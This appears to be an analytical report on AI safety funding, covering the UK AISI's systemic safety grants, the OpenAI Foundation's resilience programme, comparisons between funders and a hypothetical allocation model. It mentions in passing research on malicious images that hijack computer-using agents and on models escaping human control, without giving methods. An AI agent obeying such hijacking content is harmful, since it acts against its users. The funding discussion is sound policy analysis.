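The table below sorts the 20 projects by what each team proposed to study or build, based on the project's title and AISI's short description of the portfolio. Work on several AI agents acting together counts as interacting agents, even when it concerns one industry. A project counts under a sector or social system if its team couldn't answer the research question inside one organisation.

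| What the project studies | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A model or product | 7 | Agents that operate a computer; confidential running of models; AI facing hard choices; models that work out where a photo was taken; AI in wearable devices; agents that check information; an AI guide to investment |
| An organisation | 4 | AI in local government; operators' skills in robotics and shipping; workplace risks and trade unions; clinical use of language models |
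| A sector or social system | 5 | Disinformation during security incidents; investigation of AI incidents; AI in judicial decisions; high-hazard industries; synthetic data in self-driving cars |
| Interacting agents | 3 | Agents in competitive and cooperative games; agents in telecoms; cooperation among generative agents |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | "Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation" |

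On this count, 12 of the 20 projects look beyond a single model or product. The count is uncertain because titles are short and teams change their plans. The wearables project also promised to examine "societal vulnerabilities", and the investment guide may turn out to concern financial markets. The projects on clinics, courts and cars could each have evaluated a single tool. Other readings of the doubtful cases could give as few as five projects on models or products, or as many as eleven.

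No project title mentions how many organisations rely on the same model or what they would do without it. The project on self-driving cars comes closest, since manufacturers that train on similar synthetic data could share the same blind spots. No title mentions electricity, water, food or schools either, although the call included all four. Either few teams proposed such projects or the ones that did were turned down, and the published figures don't show which.

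### Projects on the model side

"AI and Hard Choices" is the hardest project to reconcile with the exclusion. AISI describes it as exploring improvements to AI decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which is close to AISI's own description of model safety. A possible defence draws on the work of Ruth Chang, one of the project's leaders, a philosopher known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. A model built to rank every pair of options will rank these too, and if many courts and hospitals use it, they will all inherit the same false ranking. A model that recognised such cases could pass them to a person, and the project would then be partly about who decides. The title doesn't make clear whether the team studied that side of the problem.

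The project on agents that operate a computer promised evaluations and certification. Evaluation is ordinary model testing, but certification has a better claim to be systemic, because a hospital or council that can't test an agent itself could rely on a certificate. *MIP against Agent* (2025), the only related publication so far, is closer to testing. It concerns malicious images that hijack agents of this kind, and it acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Adel Bibi, one of the project's leaders. It dates from March 2025, before AISI had announced the awards, so the funding probably contributed little to it.

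The geolocation project addresses a harm that would remain even if every model behaved as intended, because a model that works out where someone's holiday photo was taken is doing what its user asked. If one developer removed the ability, a stalker could use a rival's model. However, a single user can cause the harm, and it wouldn't stop a sector from working. AISI describes the aim as "sociotechnical solutions", meaning ones that combine technology with changes in how people and organisations use it. The project looks sound, though a strict definition of systemic risk would still exclude the societal harm it addresses.

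The conditions of the grant may explain the rest. AISI wanted proposals that were innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. With £200,000 and 12 months, a team can certainly test an agent, but it may spend most of the year negotiating if it needs contracts from forty hospitals. AISI also hoped to find groups it knew little about, and a funder doing that should expect some awards near the edge of its scope.

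Seven of the 20 funded projects (35 per cent) study a model or product. AISI could check how much selection contributed to that share by sorting the applications in the same way. If about 35 per cent of applicants proposed such work, the portfolio reflects who applied, and the remedy is a clearer call. If only 15 per cent did, reviewers or AISI favoured it, and the remedy is to change the reviewers or their instructions.

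### A new name and a new fund

AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, after the planned date for choosing the projects but before it announced the winners. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave affected people fewer ways to challenge it. Seven weeks after the change, AISI announced grants for work with trade unions, on local government and on the privacy of people near smart glasses and similar devices, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But AISI may have chosen those projects before the change, so its later funding is better evidence.

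In March 2025 the AI Security Institute opened the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards against misuse, methods of controlling AI, alignment, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Research on resilience, which had made up the whole of an earlier programme, was now one of four priorities.

The selection process changed as well. Under the terms in AISI's *Grants*, applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and those who passed worked with a member of AISI's research staff on the full proposal. AISI promised a decision within 12 weeks, whereas applicants for the systemic grants had waited 18 weeks from the deadline to the public announcement. Staff help can prevent a good idea from being rejected because of a poor application, but it can also steer proposals towards what the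 staff already do. That risk is bigger for work on hospitals and banks than for work on models.

The Challenge Fund both widened and narrowed eligibility, accepting universities and non-profits from anywhere in the world but excluding companies. Newton's Tree, the business behind the project on clinical language models, therefore couldn't have led a bid. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after progress reports. A charity spending £200,000 evenly over a year would have to cover nearly £17,000 a month before being reimbursed, although AISI allowed an advance in exceptional cases. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives a closing date of 1 August 2025.

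### The Societal Resilience team

AISI also began doing this kind of research itself. Its *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes societal resilience as a new activity for that year and says it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI. AISI planned to collect usage data, add interviews and field observation, and develop remedies once it understood the risks. It would focus on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't necessarily control or consent to.

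By July there was a Societal Resilience team, and AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* set out four priorities:

- critical overreliance, where people depend too much on AI to run things like energy grids, supply chains or telecoms networks
- emotional dependence on AI companions and similar products
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system as AI agents make connected decisions

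Overreliance and financial instability are systemic in the strict sense, because the feared result is the failure of a grid or a market. Emotional dependence and fraud can each harm one person even if nobody else uses the product. They become systemic only when they disrupt a larger system, for example if reports of fraud overwhelm the banks that have to investigate them. A government team may have good reasons to work on all four risks, but a funder that copied the list would fund two kinds of research under one name.

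The team chose risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it thought it could track and reduce. The last criterion keeps a small team from taking on problems it can't influence. It also favours frequent harms such as fraud, which leaves thousands of records a week, over rare ones such as a market breakdown, which may leave none for decades. The team still included financial instability, which suggests that it didn't apply the criterion mechanically.

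Its planned work comes closer to measuring dependence than the 20 projects appear to, judging by their titles. It includes mapping which sectors and user groups use frontier AI for which tasks, finding unapproved uses, and studying how individual harms could build into a crisis. In spring 2026 AISI published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents as a way to monitor what agents do. The analysis helps with mapping, but a funder would also need to know which organisations could not carry on their work if the agents stopped.

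### Whether there was a second round

The first call promised larger grants to follow. *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), published on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, reports that they were coming. According to a September 2025 update to the article, the government confirmed in July a second phase of £4 million to £4.5 million, with a call due in October. The update adds that findings from the first round went into an AISI report, "State of AI Systemic Risks".

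AISI's own pages don't support this. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no announcement of a second systemic round and no report of that name, although AISI announced its alignment grants there in February 2026. The update also mentions projects on election deepfakes and on energy, which looks doubtful because none of the 20 titles mentions either subject. The government could have announced a round elsewhere, but the second phase is best treated as unconfirmed until someone finds the call itself.

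Secondary accounts of the awards have other errors. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes the announcement of the 20 winners as a national strategy. The call and the list of awards are better starting points for studying the programme.

### What the projects have produced

The clearest result comes from a project on AI-enabled threats to information during crises, run by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Stockwell (2025) confirms in *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025* that the systemic grants paid for the project. Its report, published in February 2026, identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which such threats appeared, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

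CETaS concluded that the British government's crisis response plans can't cope with the speed and scale of AI disinformation. It wants a dedicated strategy with clear protocols for what officials do when someone uses AI to mislead the public during an emergency (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Stockwell adds in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* that the same technology can also help democracies in a crisis.

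This work fits the misinformation example. The protocols would be useful whichever model produced the fake, and they are written for the people who would have to act. The count of 15 crises is not strong enough evidence for the recommendation, because it shows that AI-generated falsehoods were present but not how much worse they made the crises. A follow-up could compare crises with many AI fakes to crises with few, measuring how long officials took to correct false reports or how far disorder spread.

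In another project, researchers at Queen Mary University of London are working with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress on ways for workers to monitor AI risks in their workplaces, according to the Digital Environment Research Institute's *Claudine Tinsman*. Carl Macrae, who leads the project on incidents, had argued earlier that AI safety should learn from air crash investigators. His *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* gives the example of a biased diagnostic system that harms many patients because it is so widely used. Such a project is clearly needed, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found that the UK still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents in April 2026.

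AISI's list of posts has no collected results from the 20 projects, about six months after their year should have ended. Academic papers often appear a year or more after a grant ends, and some findings may have gone straight to officials. But AISI's two main criteria for the first phase's success were promising directions for larger grants and a shared understanding of systemic safety among the teams "and beyond". Without a second phase, there would be no larger grants to pursue those directions, and people outside the programme are unlikely to share an understanding that nobody has published.

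### A checklist for a call

1. The definition should appear on the application form. Ask every applicant to complete the sentence "If this happens, these organisations will no longer be able to…", and reject applications that can't.
2. The exclusions should come in pairs on the same problem, as AISI's did, with at least one difficult pair. For example, testing whether an agent can fall for a malicious image is out, while finding out which council services would stop if it did is in. Say whether AI tools built to defend a sector qualify.
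3. The horizon should be a condition in the world, with a rough date beside it. The grant should last long enough for a team to get its data and still have time to study them.
4. The required evidence should include some sign that an organisation will provide data or access, and a result that would count against the applicant's concern.
5. The reviewers of each application should include someone who runs the kind of service it concerns. Spend the most reading time on the middle group, or draw lots there. If the funder overrules the panel, it should publish the reason.
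6. The measure of success should be something outsiders can check by a fixed date, such as a public report from every team, including those that found nothing, and a list of decisions that changed as a result.

Asking applicants to have access to data could exclude the newcomers AISI hoped to find, because a small charity may lack the partners a university hospital will already have. A funder could offer planning grants first. Thirty grants of £10,000 would cost £300,000, leaving enough of a £4 million budget for 18 full awards. Each team would have three months to persuade hospitals, councils or banks to cooperate. The funder would then learn in which sectors organisations are willing to share their contracts before it committed the rest of the money.

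## Dividing money between model safety and societal risk

A funder can call research on models "resilience" and research on society "safety", so a programme's name and total budget are poor guides to how it divides its money. One example is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026), the foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, then pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion within a year.

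### Four areas under one label

One of the Foundation's programmes is AI Resilience, whose launch Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) dates to 1 June. The programme's head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, describes it in an essay. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants, according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and would begin with four areas:

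- bio-resilience, to help prevent engineered pandemics
- cyber-resilience, to protect critical systems, especially those of organisations that can't afford strong defences
- AI model safety, "to solidify humanity's control of the models we create"
- AI's impact on young people, beginning with independent research

Only the third area is about changing or testing models. Bio-resilience work takes place outside the model, but it addresses a harm that one attacker using one model could cause. A chatbot can also harm a child even if no other child uses it. Cyber-resilience is closest to systemic risk in the strict sense, because the feared result is that a water company or hospital stops working, although the cause is an attack. None of the four areas explicitly covers the loss of an AI product that many organisations depend on. An applicant could probably fit a project on this under cyber-resilience,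 but would have to argue for it.

There is a sensible case for putting model safety in the same programme as societal risk. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that they now see alignment as one part of the problem. The essay's precedents also combine both levels. Insulated wires made electrical products safer, while hydrants and fire departments protected whole cities from fire. One team responsible for both model safety and societal risk can compare them and move money to whichever looks better.

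Outsiders can't tell how much of the Foundation's $130 million for resilience goes to each area. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, but the Foundation could give it $100 million and the announced total would still be accurate. Anyone who cites the total as spending on societal risk is therefore overstating that spending by an unknown amount.

Zaremba counts economic effects as part of the broader resilience agenda but says the OpenAI Foundation is handling them in a separate programme because the economic transition is so large. This would take labour markets, one of the two systemic risks in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, out of AI Resilience. However, the Foundation's job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* includes "the future of the economy" in the resilience team's work.

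### The grants that followed

One large resilience grant is public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received $17.2 million to detect new pathogens sooner. Its laboratory reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without looking for any particular virus, so it could notice an engineered one that is not on any list. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend the swab programme to three more cities. If the grant comes out of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13 per cent of that sum.

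SecureBio's detection work would be useful whichever model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none. It also had funding before AI companies' foundations took an interest. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) records a $3.43 million grant for the same line of work, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving. The new grant is five times as large, so it appears to expand the budget rather than relabel existing funding, although a funder would still want to know what SecureBio could have raised elsewhere.

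The rest of the portfolio is much harder to trace. In late November 2026, none of the ten headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page mentioned the resilience grants that Zaremba had said the Foundation would share soon. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the recipients. The Foundation is still giving money. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

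The OpenAI Foundation may also still be deciding some of its strategy, since its job advertisement seeks a "founding grantmaker" for model safety who would help decide what to fund and where the gaps are. The Foundation wants this person to rank opportunities by impact, tractability and neglectedness. Supporters of model research and supporters of systemic research disagree mainly about these same three criteria.

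### A funder that owns part of a developer

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A tax filing valued this stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a finding lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, nearly thirteen times the value of the resilience grants it announced in June.

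This conflict of interest matters more for systemic research than for most model research. When a study finds a fault in a model, the company can fix it and sell a better product. But if a study finds that a country's hospitals depend too heavily on OpenAI, the obvious remedy is for some of them to buy from another company. The conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. There is no public evidence that the Foundation has turned down such a study, and its stated mission is to benefit humanity.

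The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company, as the Foundation noted when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September. The Foundation can therefore require the company to act on what grantees find, which an ordinary charity couldn't do. It may also end up paying outsiders to assess practices that its own committee has approved.

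Good contract terms deal with part of the problem. SecureBio, which also evaluates OpenAI's models, says that the grant can pay only for detection and doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may publish. The evaluation team has its own leadership and budget. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, OpenAI the company accepted similar terms in November for $2 million of child safety research, with the teams controlling their conclusions and free to publish negative findings. Such terms protect studies that have been funded but do nothing for studies the funder never chose, so it would help to have outsiders select the projects on market concentration and dependence.

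Other donors are less closely tied to one developer but may still depend on the industry. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan warns that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A serious AI failure could then reduce both share prices and research budgets just when governments most needed the research. Funders can limit this risk by setting aside several years of a grant in cash.

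### Comparing programmes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the closest to a fair comparison, because it has funded both kinds of research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI later announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. That is nearly seven times the £4 million first phase of its systemic safety grants. The ratio overstates AISI's own preference for alignment, because the £27 million includes money the project attracted from companies, charities and other governments, and because AISI also has staff working on societal resilience.

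One of them was OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million, more than the entire first phase of the systemic grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the purpose as independent work on "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI". The company argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that outsiders can pursue ideas that differ from those of the leading developers. Companies therefore fund model research by outside groups as well as their own.

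Companies also started the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers, along with charities such as Schmidt Sciences. The fund's aims include responsible development of frontier models and independent, standardised evaluations. Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, and in 2025 committed $10 million of its own to 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety.

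The Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller charity, started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million to study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. This work is closely related to the feedback and contagion problems that arise when agents interact, though a project that trains agents to cooperate also changes a model. Outside Britain, the US National Science Foundation and philanthropic partners offered $20 million in 2023 for research on systems that learn from data and remain safe. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, was mainly about engineering, so a study of hospital purchasing would not have fit it well.

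| Programme | Amount | Main subject | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | More than $130m | Biology, cyber, model safety, young people | Grants being finalised in June 2026 |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27m | Alignment | All backers' support since July 2025 |
| UK systemic safety grants | £4m | Risks outside the model | Budget for the first phase |
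| Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research | $36m | Model safety | One grant |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10m | Safety research and evaluation | The whole fund since late 2023 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Basic science of AI safety | A programme announced in 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15m | Cooperation involving AI | Commitment at its start in 2021 |
| US National Science Foundation | $20m | Safe systems that learn from data | Money offered in 2023, with partners |

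Adding up the column would give a meaningless total, because some amounts cover one grant and others several years of a programme, and some donors appear in more than one row. A single funder's figures can also differ widely depending on what they count. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for resilience and disease research in the years ahead, approved $1 billion in eight months for all its programmes, and awarded about $41 million in 2025.

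The table's third column is more useful. Most rows cover alignment, evaluation or the engineering of safe systems. The OpenAI Foundation's programme and the British systemic grants include work outside the model, and the Cooperative AI Foundation focuses mainly on interactions between agents. The table omits grants from health ministries, central banks and social science councils, so it can't show that societal risk receives less money overall.

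### What researchers publish

Paper counts are another measure of where research attention goes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on high-risk uses, including health care and finance.

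In a narrower count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted by subject 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered whether each company had a commercial or other reason to do more work on each subject, since companies may keep some results private. They named three subjects on which the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to do much more. One was multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when AI systems interact.

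Both counts support the view that companies concentrate on the model, but neither measures money. A large evaluation may produce fewer papers than a small project. Strauss and colleagues covered only six universities, all strong in computer science, so their count would miss a sociologist studying AI in Danish courts, for example. The forecast about multi-agent safety may also be out of date already, because the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI an obvious reason to study how agents influence one another.

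Grants alone may also fail to fill these gaps. Researchers may write little about deployed systems because the companies hold the usage records. If so, another £5 million of grants would mostly produce more papers based on the same limited public data. The money would do more if the funder first negotiated access to the records for all its grantees, because a single university team has little power to obtain it.

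### Whether companies neglect societal risk

The usual argument for funding research on systemic risk is that charitable or public money should achieve more where companies have less reason to spend. If a model insults customers or deletes their files, its developer loses business, so the developer pays to fix the problem. But hospitals' dependence on a model costs its developer little unless the model fails.

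The companies' recent behaviour supports the half of this argument about model safety. Zaremba accepts that they invest substantial resources in it. In November OpenAI also began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

But companies also spend on reducing societal risk when it serves their interests. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services. That is nearly eight times the Foundation's first resilience grants, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI can set the price at which it values access, and much of the help consists of using its own product. A water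 company that accepts the help may become better protected against attackers but also more dependent on OpenAI. Researchers should study this dependence, though OpenAI is unlikely to fund them.

OpenAI's research grants for societal subjects are much smaller. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the call. Nine of the projects concern the economy, including taxation and workers' benefits, and five concern resilience, including one on sharing information about AI and biological risks across borders. None is designed to measure how many organisations rely on the same model. The projects have an average of about $71,000 in cash and six months to work, so few could have obtained the contracts needed to measure this.

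A defender of model research can reasonably reply that "companies fund model safety" is too general. Companies have stronger reasons to pay for research that makes a product more reliable next quarter than for research that might show they should delay a release, and an evaluator who depends on their fees has an incentive to be lenient. Independent testing may therefore be as neglected as hospital resilience. Zaremba makes a similar case for independent institutions despite the companies' spending.

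Institutions outside AI also have reason to fund systemic research. A central bank wants to know whether banks will fail together, and a health ministry wants to know whether hospitals can treat patients during an outage. If their budgets already cover the work, an AI safety funder adds little. These institutions have been slow to act, as the financial surveys show, but a funder should ask them before assuming that nobody else will pay.

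### Tractability and severity

Research on individual models is usually quicker to carry out and put into practice, because it needs the cooperation of fewer organisations. Ministers may ignore the advice that comes out of research on systemic risk, and many of its results will apply only to one country's hospitals or payment system.

Some basic facts about systemic risk would be cheap to collect. A register of which model each hospital depends on would require cooperation but no scientific breakthrough. The first £1 million spent on such work might achieve more than the tenth, whereas another £1 million for alignment would add to already large company budgets. This argument supports a few early projects, but it doesn't show that systemic research would remain the better use of money if its budget grew tenfold.

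The strongest argument for prioritizing model safety is the severity of the harm it could prevent. Suppose an alignment project reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. A hospital study that saved 500 lives would be an excellent project, but its benefit would be one-sixteenth as large. People who think extinction has a substantial probability can reasonably conclude that most of the money should go to preventing models from escaping control or helping to make pathogens.

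Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, and if the true figure were one in a hundred million, the project would be worth 80 lives. The hospital study's figure of 500 is uncertain too, but a researcher could check it against records. Two careful reviewers could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred on the extinction project, and neither could show the other to be wrong. This doesn't justify ignoring extinction, because a risk can be large even when its size is hard to estimate.

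The severity of a harm is also a poor guide to whether a project works at the level of models or of society. SecureBio's project addresses one of the most severe harms without changing any model. Making a chatbot's restaurant recommendations more accurate changes the model but prevents no catastrophe. The slow loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be severe and spread across society. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophe should say so and accept projects at either level, instead of using "model safety" as shorthand.

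### When the label gets too broad

Researchers who work on catastrophic risks have reason to worry that if "AI safety" comes to include every social effect of AI, a foundation can announce the same safety budget while spending less on preventing disasters. Money announced for societal risk can also go to model research instead, as appears to have happened with seven of the 20 British systemic grants.

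Another complaint is that systemic safety is social science under a new name. Long before ChatGPT, economists were studying automation and sociologists were studying how organisations lose skills. Applicants can add "frontier AI" to a project's title without changing the research. If a research council would have funded the project anyway, the safety funder has only replaced the council's money with its own.

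Established methods can still answer questions that nobody has studied. For example, difference-in-differences is a standard method in economics, but using it to measure how an AI outage affects urgent care would tell a ministry something new. A funder can require applicants to name the closest existing study and state what would change if the AI product were ordinary software. A good answer might be that every hospital receives the same faulty update within an hour, or that the model makes mistakes staff no longer know how to catch. If nothing would change, the project belongs with a general social science funder.

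Separate budgets would help with both complaints. The OpenAI Foundation could keep model safety in its resilience programme and still publish the amount for each area. For projects that belong to both areas, such as tests of how groups of agents behave in a payment system, it could split the grant between the two budget lines or create a third. Some of these splits would be arbitrary, but separate figures would be much less misleading than a single total.

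### An invented allocation

To see how neglect could outweigh a difference in effectiveness, suppose research on models averts 10 units of harm for each £1 million, and systemic research averts 5. Companies would have funded 70 per cent of the model research anyway. Other funders, such as health ministries, would have paid for 10 per cent of the systemic research. The added value of £1 million is the harm averted multiplied by the share that would not otherwise have happened:

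Model research: 10 × (1 − 0.70) = 3

Systemic research: 5 × (1 − 0.10) = 4.5

The grant does more good in systemic research, even though model research is twice as effective. This result depends heavily on the 70 per cent figure for the share of model research that companies would have funded anyway. At 55 per cent the two options are equal, since 10 × 0.45 is also 4.5. Below that, model research is the better choice.

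| Share of model research that companies would fund anyway | Added value of model research | Added value of systemic research |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 55% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The calculation treats money that a grant replaces as wasted, which may be too pessimistic. A company that no longer has to pay for a project may spend the money on other safety work. Suppose each £1 million freed for companies or other funders averts r units of harm. Each £1 million granted then averts 3 + 0.7r units if it goes to model research and 4.5 + 0.1r if it goes to systemic research. Model research averts more harm if r is above 2.5. If the savings go to advertising, r is zero and systemic research averts more, as in the original calculation.

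Even when systemic research achieves more for the same money, the funder shouldn't necessarily give it everything. Suppose each additional £1 million in either field achieves 10 per cent less than the one before. The first £1 million for systemic research adds 4.5 units, the second about 4.1, and the fifth just under 3, which is less than the first £1 million for model research would add. A funder with £10 million would do best by giving £7 million to systemic research and £3 million to model research.

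All the inputs are unknown. No one has a common unit for comparing a prevented outage with a slightly smaller chance of extinction, or a reliable estimate of how far £1 million of research would reduce either risk. The 10 per cent decline is also a guess. The shares that others would have funded are easier to investigate, because funders turn down many good applicants and can ask them whether they found funding elsewhere.

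The UK systemic programme turned down 62 shortlisted teams. If six of them did their projects with other money, that would be about 10 per cent. The Alignment Project could ask its own rejected applicants specifically about company funding, but it would need a fairly large sample. If 21 of 30 rejected teams had found company funding, the estimate would be 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 50 to 85 per cent, which includes the break-even point of 55. With 70 out of 100, the interval would be roughly 60 to 79 per cent. That is entirely above the break-even point, so it would settle that part of the argument if the rejected teams resemble the successful ones.
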